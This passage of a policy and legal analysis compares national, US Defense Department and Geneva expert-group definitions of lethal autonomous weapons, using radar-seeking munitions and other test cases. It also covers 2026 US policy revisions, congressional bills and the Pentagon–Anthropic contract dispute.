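The Dutch definition fits the munitions without a link almost perfectly, as expected, since the advisers gave the Harpy as an example of such a weapon.

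If the planning agent described earlier replaced the fixed software, it could be told only that friendly aircraft must be able to cross safely, and might then decide to bomb a power station. In that case, Britain's definition might apply if the ministry accepted that the agent understood the order. France's would apply if engineers had allowed the agent to add targets outside its assigned framework. Russia would still consider the weapon a munition, and China's criteria would still not all be met unless the agent killed indiscriminately and nobody could stop it. The Dutch definition would not cover the agent either, because the power station matched no predefined criteria.

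The Dutch advisory report *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (AIV/CAVV, 2021) called for a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons, which set or change their own objectives, on the ground that nobody could use them lawfully. It called for better regulation of other autonomous weapons.

### The case for a high threshold

A weapon that can change its own rules poses a problem that older weapons, such as sea mines, do not. Before launching the munitions, the commander can judge whether striking any radar in the area would be lawful. That judgement applies only while the munitions keep searching for radars. If they added telephone masts to their target profile because the enemy was using the phone network to pass on warnings, the attack would no longer be the one the commander approved. The French committee thought such weapons would break the chain of command and give no assurance of compliance with the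 law of armed conflict.

The threshold also excludes existing air defences. A ship's crew may have no time to respond to an incoming missile, and in 2017 the British ministry argued that this can make an automatic response easier to justify legally. Russia says automation lets existing systems discriminate between targets accurately.

Even governments that want new rules share the concern. The Dutch foreign and defence ministers, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons but insisted that it exclude the Goalkeeper and Patriot air-defence systems. They also wanted every state developing autonomous weapons to join, which those states would be unlikely to do if the ban covered their air defences.

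### The case against it

The same ministers warned that an excessively narrow definition could produce a ban "without any practical effect". Britain and France renounced weapons that they said did not exist. Article 36, quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard, said that such British statements "could appear progressive without actually applying any constraint" on the development of increasingly autonomous weapons. Lawfare objected similarly to China's five features, arguing that a ban on weapons with all of them could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise the development of others. Article 36 called the French idea of full autonomy a "fantastical and unhelpful basis for boundary definition" in a later issue of Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

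Taddeo and Blanchard accept that thinking about future weapons can help regulators get ahead of technology, but they consider it harmful here because it draws attention away from weapons that armies have or soon will have. They also thought AI was very unlikely ever to acquire the understanding that the British definition requires. That prediction looks less certain now that language-model agents can take a goal in ordinary words and work out the steps themselves. But these agents also make the definition harder to apply, since a government could accept that an agent can do all this and still deny that it understands.

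These thresholds also do not match the harm that civilians face. The munitions can hit a radar beside a clinic, or mistake another transmitter for a radar, without changing any of their rules. A ban limited to machines that change their own objectives would not address either error.

The seriousness of the objection depends on which rules apply to weapons below the threshold. The French committee wanted every mission of a partially autonomous weapon to have a defined framework, including a target, limits of time and space, and rules of engagement. Only the chain of command could change the targets during the mission. The committee also wanted France to refuse to make or export LAWS, which could become a real sacrifice if other countries built them. The committee only gives advice, but if France held to all this, the high threshold would be one part of a demanding policy. The objection is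 much harder to answer in the cases of China, which would leave the lower tier to each country's discretion, and Russia, which sees no convincing reason for any new restrictions.

### Comparing the official definitions

Taddeo and Blanchard collected 12 definitions that states and international organisations put forward between 2012 and 2020. Germany and France both defined LAWS narrowly. Germany's definition requires that they "completely exclude the human factor" from decisions about their employment. Norway described fully autonomous weapons as ones that search for, identify and attack targets without an operator, but excluded existing weapons that operate within very tight limits of space and time. NATO described an autonomous system as one that pursues goals "within defined parameters", so a system can have human-set limits and still count as autonomous.

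They concluded from this comparison that a definition should address autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and the purpose of use. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can at least change its internal state to pursue a given goal in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention. People deploy it to apply physical force, and it can identify, select or attack a target by itself. It *may* also be able to change its own rules, and it may operate with or without human control. A lethal autonomous weapon is one meant for use against people.

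The French committee's distinction depends on a feature that is optional in Taddeo and Blanchard's definition. Their definition would count the radar munitions as autonomous, because they switch from searching to attacking when a signal matches. It would also include supervised air defences. Taddeo and Blanchard intended the definition to be neutral about whether such weapons are acceptable, so a treaty that used it would need a separate test for which of these weapons to prohibit.

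The Geneva expert group has not settled on any of these versions. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a "non-exhaustive compilation of definitions and characterizations" among the documents of the group's 2023 session, and UNODA's *What are LAWS?* refers readers to it for an overview. The group's later drafts have characterised the weapons by the tasks they perform.

In 2025 Russia observed that international law has no agreed definition of weapons with AI. China's *Working paper* (2025), written for the treaty members' meeting that November, supported further talks but offered no new wording. France and the Netherlands, despite their different definitions, joined nine other European states in a 2025 paper on the "human element". The paper appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

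## The United States definition: selecting and engaging targets

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called DoDD 3000.09, classifies a weapon by who selects its targets, regardless of whether the machine understands an order or can rewrite its own mission. The department first issued this directive in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It is internal policy rather than law, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

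### The three categories

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action from an operator. The definition includes operator-supervised systems, which are designed to let a person step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The 2015 Dutch definition, by contrast, excludes weapons that have an off switch.

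A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. As long as the operator decides which targets to attack, the software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot and steer the weapon on its final approach.

The directive defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". The new definitions therefore do not let software do an operator's job, even though they replace the 2012 phrase "human operator" with "operator". It is less clear whether a commander can be the operator, because the directive mentions commanders and operators separately, and a commander who orders a mission may never operate the weapon.

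The definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap because the first depends on what a weapon *can* do and the second on what people *intend* it to do. A drone that can choose its own targets, but whose users always choose them, fits both. The Department of Defense deals with this by making combatant commanders, who lead US forces in a region or field of operations, responsible for using each weapon as approved. A semi-autonomous weapon therefore doesn't need a technical lock that stops it from acting alone.

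### A group of targets or a type of target

In the example of the six radar munitions, the commander set the objective and engineers wrote the target profile, but no operator selected a target in the directive's sense. A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla, not a general class of targets or a specific type, such as one model of tank. The munitions attack anything that matches a type of radar, so they are autonomous. A recall link would make them operator-supervised.

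Suppose instead that reconnaissance finds three radars on a hill, and an operator sends three munitions to destroy only those radars. If no other radar is near enough for the munitions to detect, this is a semi-autonomous attack. The munitions, profile and objective are the same as before, and the only difference is that a person selected the radars. The American test can therefore distinguish weapons that a test of human-set objectives cannot, because a person sets the objective of every weapon but selects the targets of only some.

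An operator can also select a target indirectly, as when a pilot times the launch of a homing missile so that its seeker will find only the intended aircraft. The directive counts such missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" of this result, but it sets no minimum probability. A crew that is 99% sure which aircraft the missile will find has clearly selected that aircraft, but it becomes harder to say the crew selected the target when more aircraft are nearby.

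### What the 2023 text changed

The Pentagon described the reissue as modest. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) wrote for its news service that the core of the policy was unchanged, and attributed the update to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment. Breaking Defense reported that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24, with ethical principles for AI, a flow chart and a new working group, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. However, some wording changes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) matter for classification.

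| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | A "determination" that a target "is to be engaged" | The "identification" of a target "for engagement" |
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, but not a class or type |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start selecting new targets | No separate rule |
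| Urgent waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |

The definition of a specific target group was the most useful addition. The 2012 text had no such definition, so a commander could have argued that "the enemy's radars" were a group and that ordering an attack on them counted as selecting the targets.

The new definition of target selection is harder to assess. The older wording defined selection as a determination that something is to be attacked. That sounds like a decision, so it fitted people better than machines. The new wording defines selection as identification, which software does routinely. But the semi-autonomous category also allows software to identify *potential* targets, so readers now have to distinguish identifying an object as a possible target from identifying it "for engagement".

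The loss of the communications rule may matter less than it seems. If a drone's designers intend it to choose new targets whenever its radio link fails, it has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 text requires senior officials to review weapons with such a mode. Waiving that review might not remove the need for a legal review, because another paragraph requires one for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

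### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials at each of two stages. The first stage comes before formal development, which begins at Milestone B for major programmes and after the preliminary design review for others. The officials at this stage are the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows appropriate levels of human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the testing plans.

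The second review comes before fielding, which means putting the weapon into operational use. This includes sending a prototype to war, but not experiments or exercises. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research official, and the other two reviewers remain. They now require test evidence, trained operators, an interface those operators can readily understand, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it behaves in unintended ways.

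The directive exempts four kinds of system from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel, meaning equipment, as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by attacking only materiel;
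- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against materiel.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was added after 2012 and lacks the condition that the attack be sudden or massed. Exempt weapons must still be tested and receive the ordinary approvals, and department guidance must require officials to document why each one is exempt.

An approved weapon needs a new review before development and another before fielding if its algorithms, kinds of target or intended environment change substantially. Officials who had approved the radar munitions for open country would probably have to review them again if the army wanted to use them against mobile phone masts in a city.

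In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the whole procedure. The directive does not define urgency. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, notify Congress of any waiver, and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the United States has approved and deployed.

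The public knows little about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) quoted a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When the group asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since 2012, an official declined to discuss individual systems. There may have been no reviews, or only secret ones. The armed forces may also have avoided the procedure by keeping to exempt weapons.

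### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, since its review is a process for approving them. An offensive weapon that searches for its own targets must pass both stages of the review, but the text does not require reviewers to reject it.

The belief that a human must be in the loop is more persistent, and the Pentagon has encouraged it. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 NOTUS article, quotes a defence official as saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". This may be a fair description of how US forces have used their weapons, but the directive never uses the phrase "in the loop", and it defines an autonomous weapon as a machine that can select and engage targets without waiting for a person.

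The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that people can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. A commander who studied the area carefully before releasing the radar munitions might satisfy the standard without seeing any of the targets.

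Noah Tan argues in Just Security that, on a natural reading of the directive, the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Tan adds that the Pentagon has not said so directly. The directive describes how officials would authorise such a weapon but does not record whether they have.

### The categories applied to real weapons

The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is autonomous in its usual role because its crew does not select a specific radar for it to attack. If the United States developed a Harpy today, the weapon would need both senior reviews, since none of the exemptions covers an offensive weapon that destroys its targets.

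A ship's close-in defence gun, such as Phalanx, also counts as autonomous in automatic mode. Britain called the same gun automated because people set its parameters. Those parameters do not matter under the American test, because nobody selects the individual missiles the gun shoots down. The gun is exempt from senior review as long as its crew supervises it and uses it against materiel targets to defend the ship from sudden or massed attacks. The exemption would no longer apply if the navy wanted the gun to select people as targets.

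The Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition made by AeroVironment, is closer to a guided missile. In the earlier versions that Just Security describes, an operator flew the munition for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. If the data link failed, the munition could keep pursuing the chosen target. That makes it semi-autonomous, a category in which the directive allows a weapon to home in by itself on a target that an operator has selected.

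Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, combined human target selection with more capable software. Operators chose target groups on airfields deep inside Russia. If the radio signal failed, their drones could adjust course, identify and prioritise targets by computer vision, and detonate without further instructions. The drones fit the semi-autonomous category if the group consisted of particular aircraft at a particular base, but less well if the operators' only instruction was to find bombers.

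The Turkish-made Kargu-2 is harder to classify because the facts are in dispute. A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya against logistics convoys and retreating forces, without a data connection between the operator and the munition. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and states that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. The missing data connection does not settle the question, because the classification depends on who selected the target and when. A drone that loses contact after someone has chosen a vehicle is semi-autonomous, like the Switchblade, while one that finds the vehicle itself after losing contact is autonomous.

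Russia's V2U fits the autonomous category if the reports about it are right. Ukrainian intelligence, which examines captured Russian weapons for a country at war with Russia, describes it as an autonomous munition. Even if that description of the drone's capabilities is accurate, it would not establish how Russian crews use the drone on a given mission.

### The tank formation that scatters

Tan uses a hypothetical case to test the definition of a specific target group. Reconnaissance aircraft detect a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. The formation is almost identical to the directive's example of a group that an operator can select. But the swarm takes off 20 minutes after the sighting, and the tanks have scattered for cover by the time it arrives. It is uncertain whether the drones are then permitted to hunt for them one by one.

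On one view, the tanks are still the targets the operator selected, because moving to a wood does not change which tanks they are. By the same reasoning, a missile does not become autonomous when its target changes direction.

But the drones may be unable to recognise those particular tanks. Suppose the tanks can travel cross-country at 20 kilometres an hour. After 20 minutes, each could be anywhere within about 6.7 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of roughly 140 square kilometres, which is larger than the search area of the radar munitions. Other tanks of the same model may be there as well, including some that have broken down or whose crews have surrendered. If the drones' cameras can recognise only the model, the drones are in practice attacking a type of target in an area, which the directive excludes from the definition of a specific target group.

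The better answer therefore depends on what the drones can distinguish. If they tracked each tank continuously from the first sighting, the operator's choice still determines what they hit. If they lost the tanks and have to work out which ones belonged to the formation, the software makes part of the selection. Tan similarly writes that a new search would arguably break the chain of human judgment.

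The directive already partly addresses this problem by requiring semi-autonomous weapons, like autonomous ones, to finish an engagement within a time frame, area and other limits that match the intentions of commanders and operators. If they cannot, they must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. A brigade could program the drones to attack only within one kilometre of the last sighting, and otherwise to request input or turn back. But someone has to set that limit, and the rule provides little restraint if the brigade intends to destroy the tanks wherever they go.

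### How broad a target group can be

Under the directive's wording, a broad human-set objective does not count as target selection. "Destroy air-defence radars" names a class, and the directive excludes classes. An officer might get around this by rewording the order as "destroy the radars of the enemy's 5th Brigade". This names a discrete group with a fixed membership, even if nobody knows how many radars the brigade has or where they are. The munitions would behave the same way under either order, because their receivers cannot detect which brigade owns a radar.

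The examples in the directive suggest that this should not work. An operator could observe a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, and its members move together. But no rule requires the operator to have observed the group, limits the group's size, or makes a selection expire. "All enemy vehicles now in the valley" also describes a discrete group, at least for a few minutes. Tan criticises the Pentagon for leaving unclear how tightly bound a group must be, and suspects that a category such as "any armored vehicle" would be too broad.

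Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review, so this loophole lets an army field a weapon that searches for its own targets, without getting the three officials' approval, by treating a broad order as a selection. A stricter definition could require that the operator have current information about where the group is and that the weapon can tell the group's members from similar objects nearby. The rewritten order against the 5th Brigade would fail both conditions. The search for the scattered tanks would also fail both, unless the drones had kept track of them.

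Such a rule might subject ordinary homing missiles to the senior review, because information about a moving enemy is rarely complete. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by applying the stricter rule only to weapons that search over a wide area or for a long time.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, the meaning of "fully autonomous" became relevant to a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept terms that allowed any lawful use of their models, but Anthropic would not agree to the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), tension had grown after the Pentagon used AI in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

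The two positions conflicted. Because the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have kept it out of them. A promise to follow the directive would not have been equivalent to Anthropic's limit either, since the department can amend the directive or waive its review. But Anthropic's limit was ambiguous, because the directive does not define a *fully* autonomous weapon. The phrase could mean any weapon that fits the American definition of autonomous, which would include a ship's defensive gun, or only a weapon that nobody can stop, which would exclude offensive drones under loose supervision.

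Much military use of such models falls outside both readings. NOTUS reported that systems like Claude help troops identify likely targets, and that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. If people chose the targets from the software's suggestions, the weapons that struck them were not autonomous under the US definition. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, although one proposal would count targeting software as a weapon.

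### The order to revise the directive

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to complete it and required the department to review the directive every year after that. The memorandum does not specify which definitions or safeguards should change. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also for systems that are reliable, steerable and controllable.

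Its definition of steerability refers to shaping a system's behaviour so that it will "pursue a given set of objectives". Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system. A directive rewritten around these terms could give less weight to who selects the target and more to how closely the machine follows its objective. The radar munitions might then look satisfactory, since they pursue their objective exactly. This would be a large shift, and nothing in the memorandum requires it.

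The memorandum is also relevant to the dispute with Anthropic. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or prevent its use. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) interpreted this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. This reading is plausible because a contractual limit can prevent a use, but the memorandum does not explicitly mention usage terms.

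A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with six questions and asked for answers by 26 June:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including when it results from software's targeting recommendations?
2. Has the department assessed whether adversaries might use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine US access to allied territory?
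3. How is it balancing speed against the risk that an enemy will manipulate these systems into harming friendly forces or civilians?
4. What safeguards protect civilians in countries that host US forces?
5. Has the department briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory?
6. Who is responsible for reducing and responding to civilian harm, and does the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group have staff for it?

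None of the questions concerns the definitions. Gallego worried mainly that a 90-day deadline left too little time to study the effects of weaker testing and review. Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the 2015 CNAS paper and led the update of the directive under President Biden, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the current directive could adapt to new technology and that the military had its own reasons to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress could usefully codify the human role in decisions to use force.

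The deadline passed on 3 September. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest known version. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has moved ahead with the forces that would use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported a plan for a new autonomous warfare command to be in initial operation by 1 October 2027.

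### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress have tried to put definitions and limits into statute. S. 4697, which Senator Schiff introduced on 8 June, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention or communication. This definition is much wider than the directive's "select *and* engage", because a weapon has to perform only one of the tasks alone. A homing missile would count as autonomous because it engages its target without help after a pilot has chosen it, and so would a drone that identified vehicles by itself but waited for permission to fire.

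The bill also keeps a semi-autonomous category, which includes weapons that identify potential targets by themselves. Many weapons would therefore count as both autonomous and semi-autonomous. This could undo one of the bill's exemptions. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review only if they have no *capability* to function autonomously, and under the bill's wording, a weapon that can identify targets by itself has that capability. The practical effect would be smaller than the definition suggests, because the bill's main requirements apply only to weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets, or to propose courses of action.

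Schiff's bill would also prohibit a weapon from expanding its authorised targets or area without explicit human permission, which addresses the French concern about machines that change their own rules. It would restore a rule for lost communications, under which an uncrewed weapon could not attack individual targets, groups, or "general classes or specific types of targets" that an operator had not already selected. This wording was probably meant to close gaps, but it is risky because it implies that an operator can select a whole class, which contradicts the bill's definition of a specific target group. A lawyer could use it to argue that the radar munitions may keep searching for targets after they lose contact, because someone selected radars.

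Two other bills before the U.S. Congress, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* and S. 4656, stay closer to the Pentagon's language and keep "select and engage". A bipartisan proposal that Axios reported in July would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, with an exemption for missile defence. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source. The proposal suggests that the directive does not already keep a human in every loop, and the proposal itself would accept oversight instead.

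The proposal with the best prospects was part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for 2027 on 10 June, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) found that its provisions largely followed a bill by Senators Coons and Reed. The draft would write the existing review into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would also forbid using AI or autonomy to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Like the directive, the draft does not ban these technologies in general, and it urges the department to "maximize uses" of them.

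The Senate draft could go further than current policy in one way. According to the association, it would require systems to allow supervision by human operators and include ways to intervene or terminate. The current directive permits autonomous weapons that nobody supervises after launch, provided they pass the review. If the draft's requirement applied to every autonomous weapon during an attack, the United States could not field a munition like the Harpy without some means of recalling or stopping it. The draft would still not define "appropriate levels of human judgment" in detail.

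These provisions may have been changed or removed. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill, which combines the committee's version with the one the House of Representatives passed in July.

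## Definitions by task: identifying, selecting and engaging

Some drafters define autonomous weapons by the tasks the machine carries out without a person, regardless of where its objective came from. The ICRC, Switzerland and the Geneva expert group have all taken this approach. The American directive is similar, but divides weapons partly by what people intend them to do.

### The ICRC and Swiss definitions

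The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The definition is based on "critical functions", a concept the ICRC introduced in 2014. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the concept singles out the automated functions that raise ethical or legal concerns. Modern weapons also automate navigation, flight control and fault-checking, but few people object to this. A drone that flies itself but waits for a person to pick each target is therefore not autonomous in the ICRC's sense, while a fixed gun that picks its own targets and fires is.

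In 2015 the ICRC explained "select" broadly, as searching for or detecting a target, identifying it and tracking it. Selection therefore includes detection, which Roff had wanted to keep separate. The weapon must also apply the force, so a sensor that only detects things does not meet the definition.

In 2016, Switzerland proposed a wider working definition covering weapon systems that can carry out tasks governed by humanitarian law, partly or fully replacing a human in the use of force, especially in targeting. In 2018, it told the expert group that what matters is "the nature of the tasks that are performed autonomously" (quoted in Sari).

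The Swiss definition covers whichever tasks the law governs, rather than listing them. These include checking that a target is military, estimating civilian harm and calling off an attack. A missile that a pilot aims might meet the definition if its software alone determined whether to abort. The drawback is that officials must first settle which tasks the law governs, and lawyers disagree about that. For example, Sari argues that matching a signal to a stored library, which looks like a purely technical step, is also part of the attacker's legal duty to verify the target.

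### The Geneva wording, phrase by phrase

The expert group calls its wording a "characterization", partly because some states did not want to commit to a definition. The group's chair from 2024 to 2026, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, developed the wording in a series of drafts known as the rolling text. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of one or more weapons and technological components. The combination must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target", and to do so "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks".

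The parts of a **"functionally integrated combination"** need not be in one machine. Suppose a mast detects radar signals, a computer in a truck matches them to a profile and picks one, and a simple missile flies to the coordinates the computer sends. None of the three does everything, but together they find and destroy a target. Russia insisted on covering such dispersed systems. The United States disliked the phrase and preferred to refer to components "whose integrated functions enable the system" to do the tasks, which would make clear that no single component has to do them all. The chair thought everyone was aiming at much the same thing.

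**"Identify, select, and engage."** Sari found at least five meanings of "identify" in the group's debates:

- detecting an object at all;
- confirming that an object is the one target the operator chose;
- matching an object to a target profile;
- building the profile before launch;
- judging that an object is a lawful target.

According to Sari, the dominant meaning of "identify" is now profile-matching. If it meant making a legal judgement, a government could say that no existing weapon does it and that the category is therefore empty. In August 2026, South Africa proposed "positively identify" to add certainty and reliability. In a definition, that wording could perversely exclude the weapons that are worst at telling a radar from something else.

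The word "and" also narrows the category, because a system must carry out all three tasks to qualify. In 2019 the group had referred to autonomy in the identification, selection "or" engagement of a target.

A crew that watches a gun and could stop it has not intervened if it does nothing. On the most natural reading of "without intervention", then, a weapon with an off switch can still fall in the category, although the Dutch definition of 2015 excludes such weapons.

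The phrase "in the execution of these tasks" limits which human acts count. Somebody launches every weapon and decides where to send it, but does so before the machine identifies, selects and engages a particular target.

### Why setting the profile does not exempt a weapon

A government might still argue that the people who tell a weapon what to look for have identified the target themselves. Russia and Britain have both reasoned this way about existing weapons. In 2018 Britain told the Geneva group that the Phalanx gun could detect a target from parameters that people set, but could not both detect and select one by its own reasoning.

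Sub-paragraph A of the December text rules out this argument, because a system remains within the characterization even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)".

Without this provision, the category might be empty. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force, and points out that every system that finds and strikes targets by itself must have one. Sari likewise describes a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own target sets. If a human-set profile or objective were enough to exempt a weapon, a commander could release the six radar munitions over any area, for any length of time, and they would never count as autonomous.

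### From the December draft to the adopted report

The group changed its mind several times about which tasks to list and how human choices should affect a weapon's classification. The table follows Sari's account of the drafts.

| Draft | Tasks | Human choices about targets |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Identify, select and engage, or support these tasks | No provision |
| November 2024 | Identify and/or select, and engage | No provision |
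| May 2025 | Select and engage | No provision |
| December 2025 | Identify, select and engage | Setting the parameters does not exempt a system |
| June 2026 | Identify, select and engage | Setting potential targets or their characteristics does not exempt a system, but determining the specific target or group does |

The chair dropped "identify" in May 2025, reasoning that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Some states replied that these were distinct phases of targeting and worried that the shorter wording would blur the line with other weapons. The ICRC then suggested restoring the word and adding a provision on human-set targets and profiles. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegations discussed the ICRC's wording on the last day of the September session. In *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Sari argues for dropping "identify"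 again because people and machines share the work of identifying a target, and a state could use a small human contribution to one listed task to argue that a weapon falls outside the definition.

The exemption for systems whose targets are chosen by people first appeared in March 2026. Some delegations had objected that the December text could cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which armed forces can use lawfully. The draft of 5 June therefore excluded any system for which "the personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack" determine the specific target or group of targets. It also replaced "human operator in the execution of these tasks" with "a human operating the system".

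The draft final report of 7 July repeated the June wording as paragraph 25. In August the chair suggested one change, adding "specific" before "group of targets" as well, and the session that opened on 31 August spent much of its first day on that phrase. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records Pakistan's argument that armed forces usually determine groups by their characteristics, so the exemption could undo the rule before it. Pakistan was concerned about a munition that is sent against a category of objects over a wide area and a long period and chooses its own engagements. The ICRC gave the example of "tanks in general" and asked for the wording "group of specific targets", which would require people to have determined each object in the group.

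According to the UN transcript of the afternoon session, Ireland argued that the operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. The tank formation that scatters is an example of this problem, and Ireland supported a Brazilian amendment meant to address it.

When the chair circulated a revised report on 3 September, he asked delegations to leave paragraph 25 alone because his team was still working on it. He returned to it the next evening, hours before the group adopted its report, and the United Nations transcript records how he wanted states to read the new text:

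- The words "is capable of" govern the paragraph. It does not matter what a system was designed for or what its main function is.
- A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation.
- A category or class does not count as such a group if the system determines which objects in it to engage.

No delegation objected to this reading when the chair invited comments. The reading brings the Geneva characterization close to the Pentagon's directive, which also distinguishes a discrete group from a class. The chair also rejected any test based on design, so a manufacturer cannot exempt a drone that can find and attack targets on its own by marketing it as a tool for operators.

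The group adopted the report by consensus that night, as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described it as an agreement among the convention's 128 states parties. Austria later regretted that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Paragraph 25 is a working description that states can still revise, and it is not binding by itself.

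### The quarrel over "lethal"

The expert group's mandate concerns *lethal* autonomous weapon systems, but states disagree about what "lethal" adds. A May 2025 draft defined it as the capacity to kill a person. The chair removed that definition in September. Under the December text, a system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system even if it can be used without loss of life, for example to destroy objects.

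Russia wanted the main sentence to cover only engagements "causing death to a person", because otherwise it would include attacks that damage only infrastructure. The United States proposed the words "with lethal force". France and Panama objected that lethality is not a concept in humanitarian law, which protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects civilian objects.

Under Russia's wording, the same radar munition might fall within the category if it hit a radar with a crew but not if it hit an unattended one. The commander often would not know beforehand whether the radar had a crew. The American wording would cause less trouble because an explosive warhead is lethal force even if nobody is near it. However, that wording might exclude weapons that only disable equipment.

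New Zealand suggested that if states added lethality to the main sentence, they should make clear that it refers to what the weapon can do, and that a particular use need not kill anyone. The chair's explanation on 4 September supports a similar reading. He said that "is capable of" also applies to "the manner of engagement", and that sub-paragraph B concerns a system's effects.

### The radar munitions under the Geneva characterization

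Each of the six munitions combines a receiver, software and a warhead. Without human intervention, it identifies a target by matching a signal to the profile, selects that transmitter for attack and engages it by diving. The commander's objective and the engineers' profile do not exempt the munitions, because neither determines which radars they will strike. They are lethal autonomous weapon systems under the December 2025 and June 2026 texts, and under the chair's reading of the final text. A recall link does not change this classification unless somebody uses it.

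Sari reaches the same conclusion about the Harpy, the real weapon most like them, because people set in advance how close a match must be, but the weapon itself selects which radar to attack.

If reconnaissance finds three radars on a hill and an operator sends munitions against those three only, the exemption applies. An order to "destroy the radars of the enemy's 5th Brigade" is harder to classify. An officer could call the brigade "a particular formation", in the chair's words, but the munitions would still select from all the transmitters that match, so the better reading is that they remain in the category. The ICRC's wording, "group of specific targets", would have removed the ambiguity.

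The exemption also fits awkwardly with a test of capability. A drone that can search on its own may fall outside the category when its crew sends it against one particular truck, and inside it the next day when the crew sends it to look for trucks, even though its capability has not changed.

### Mines, torpedoes and missile defences

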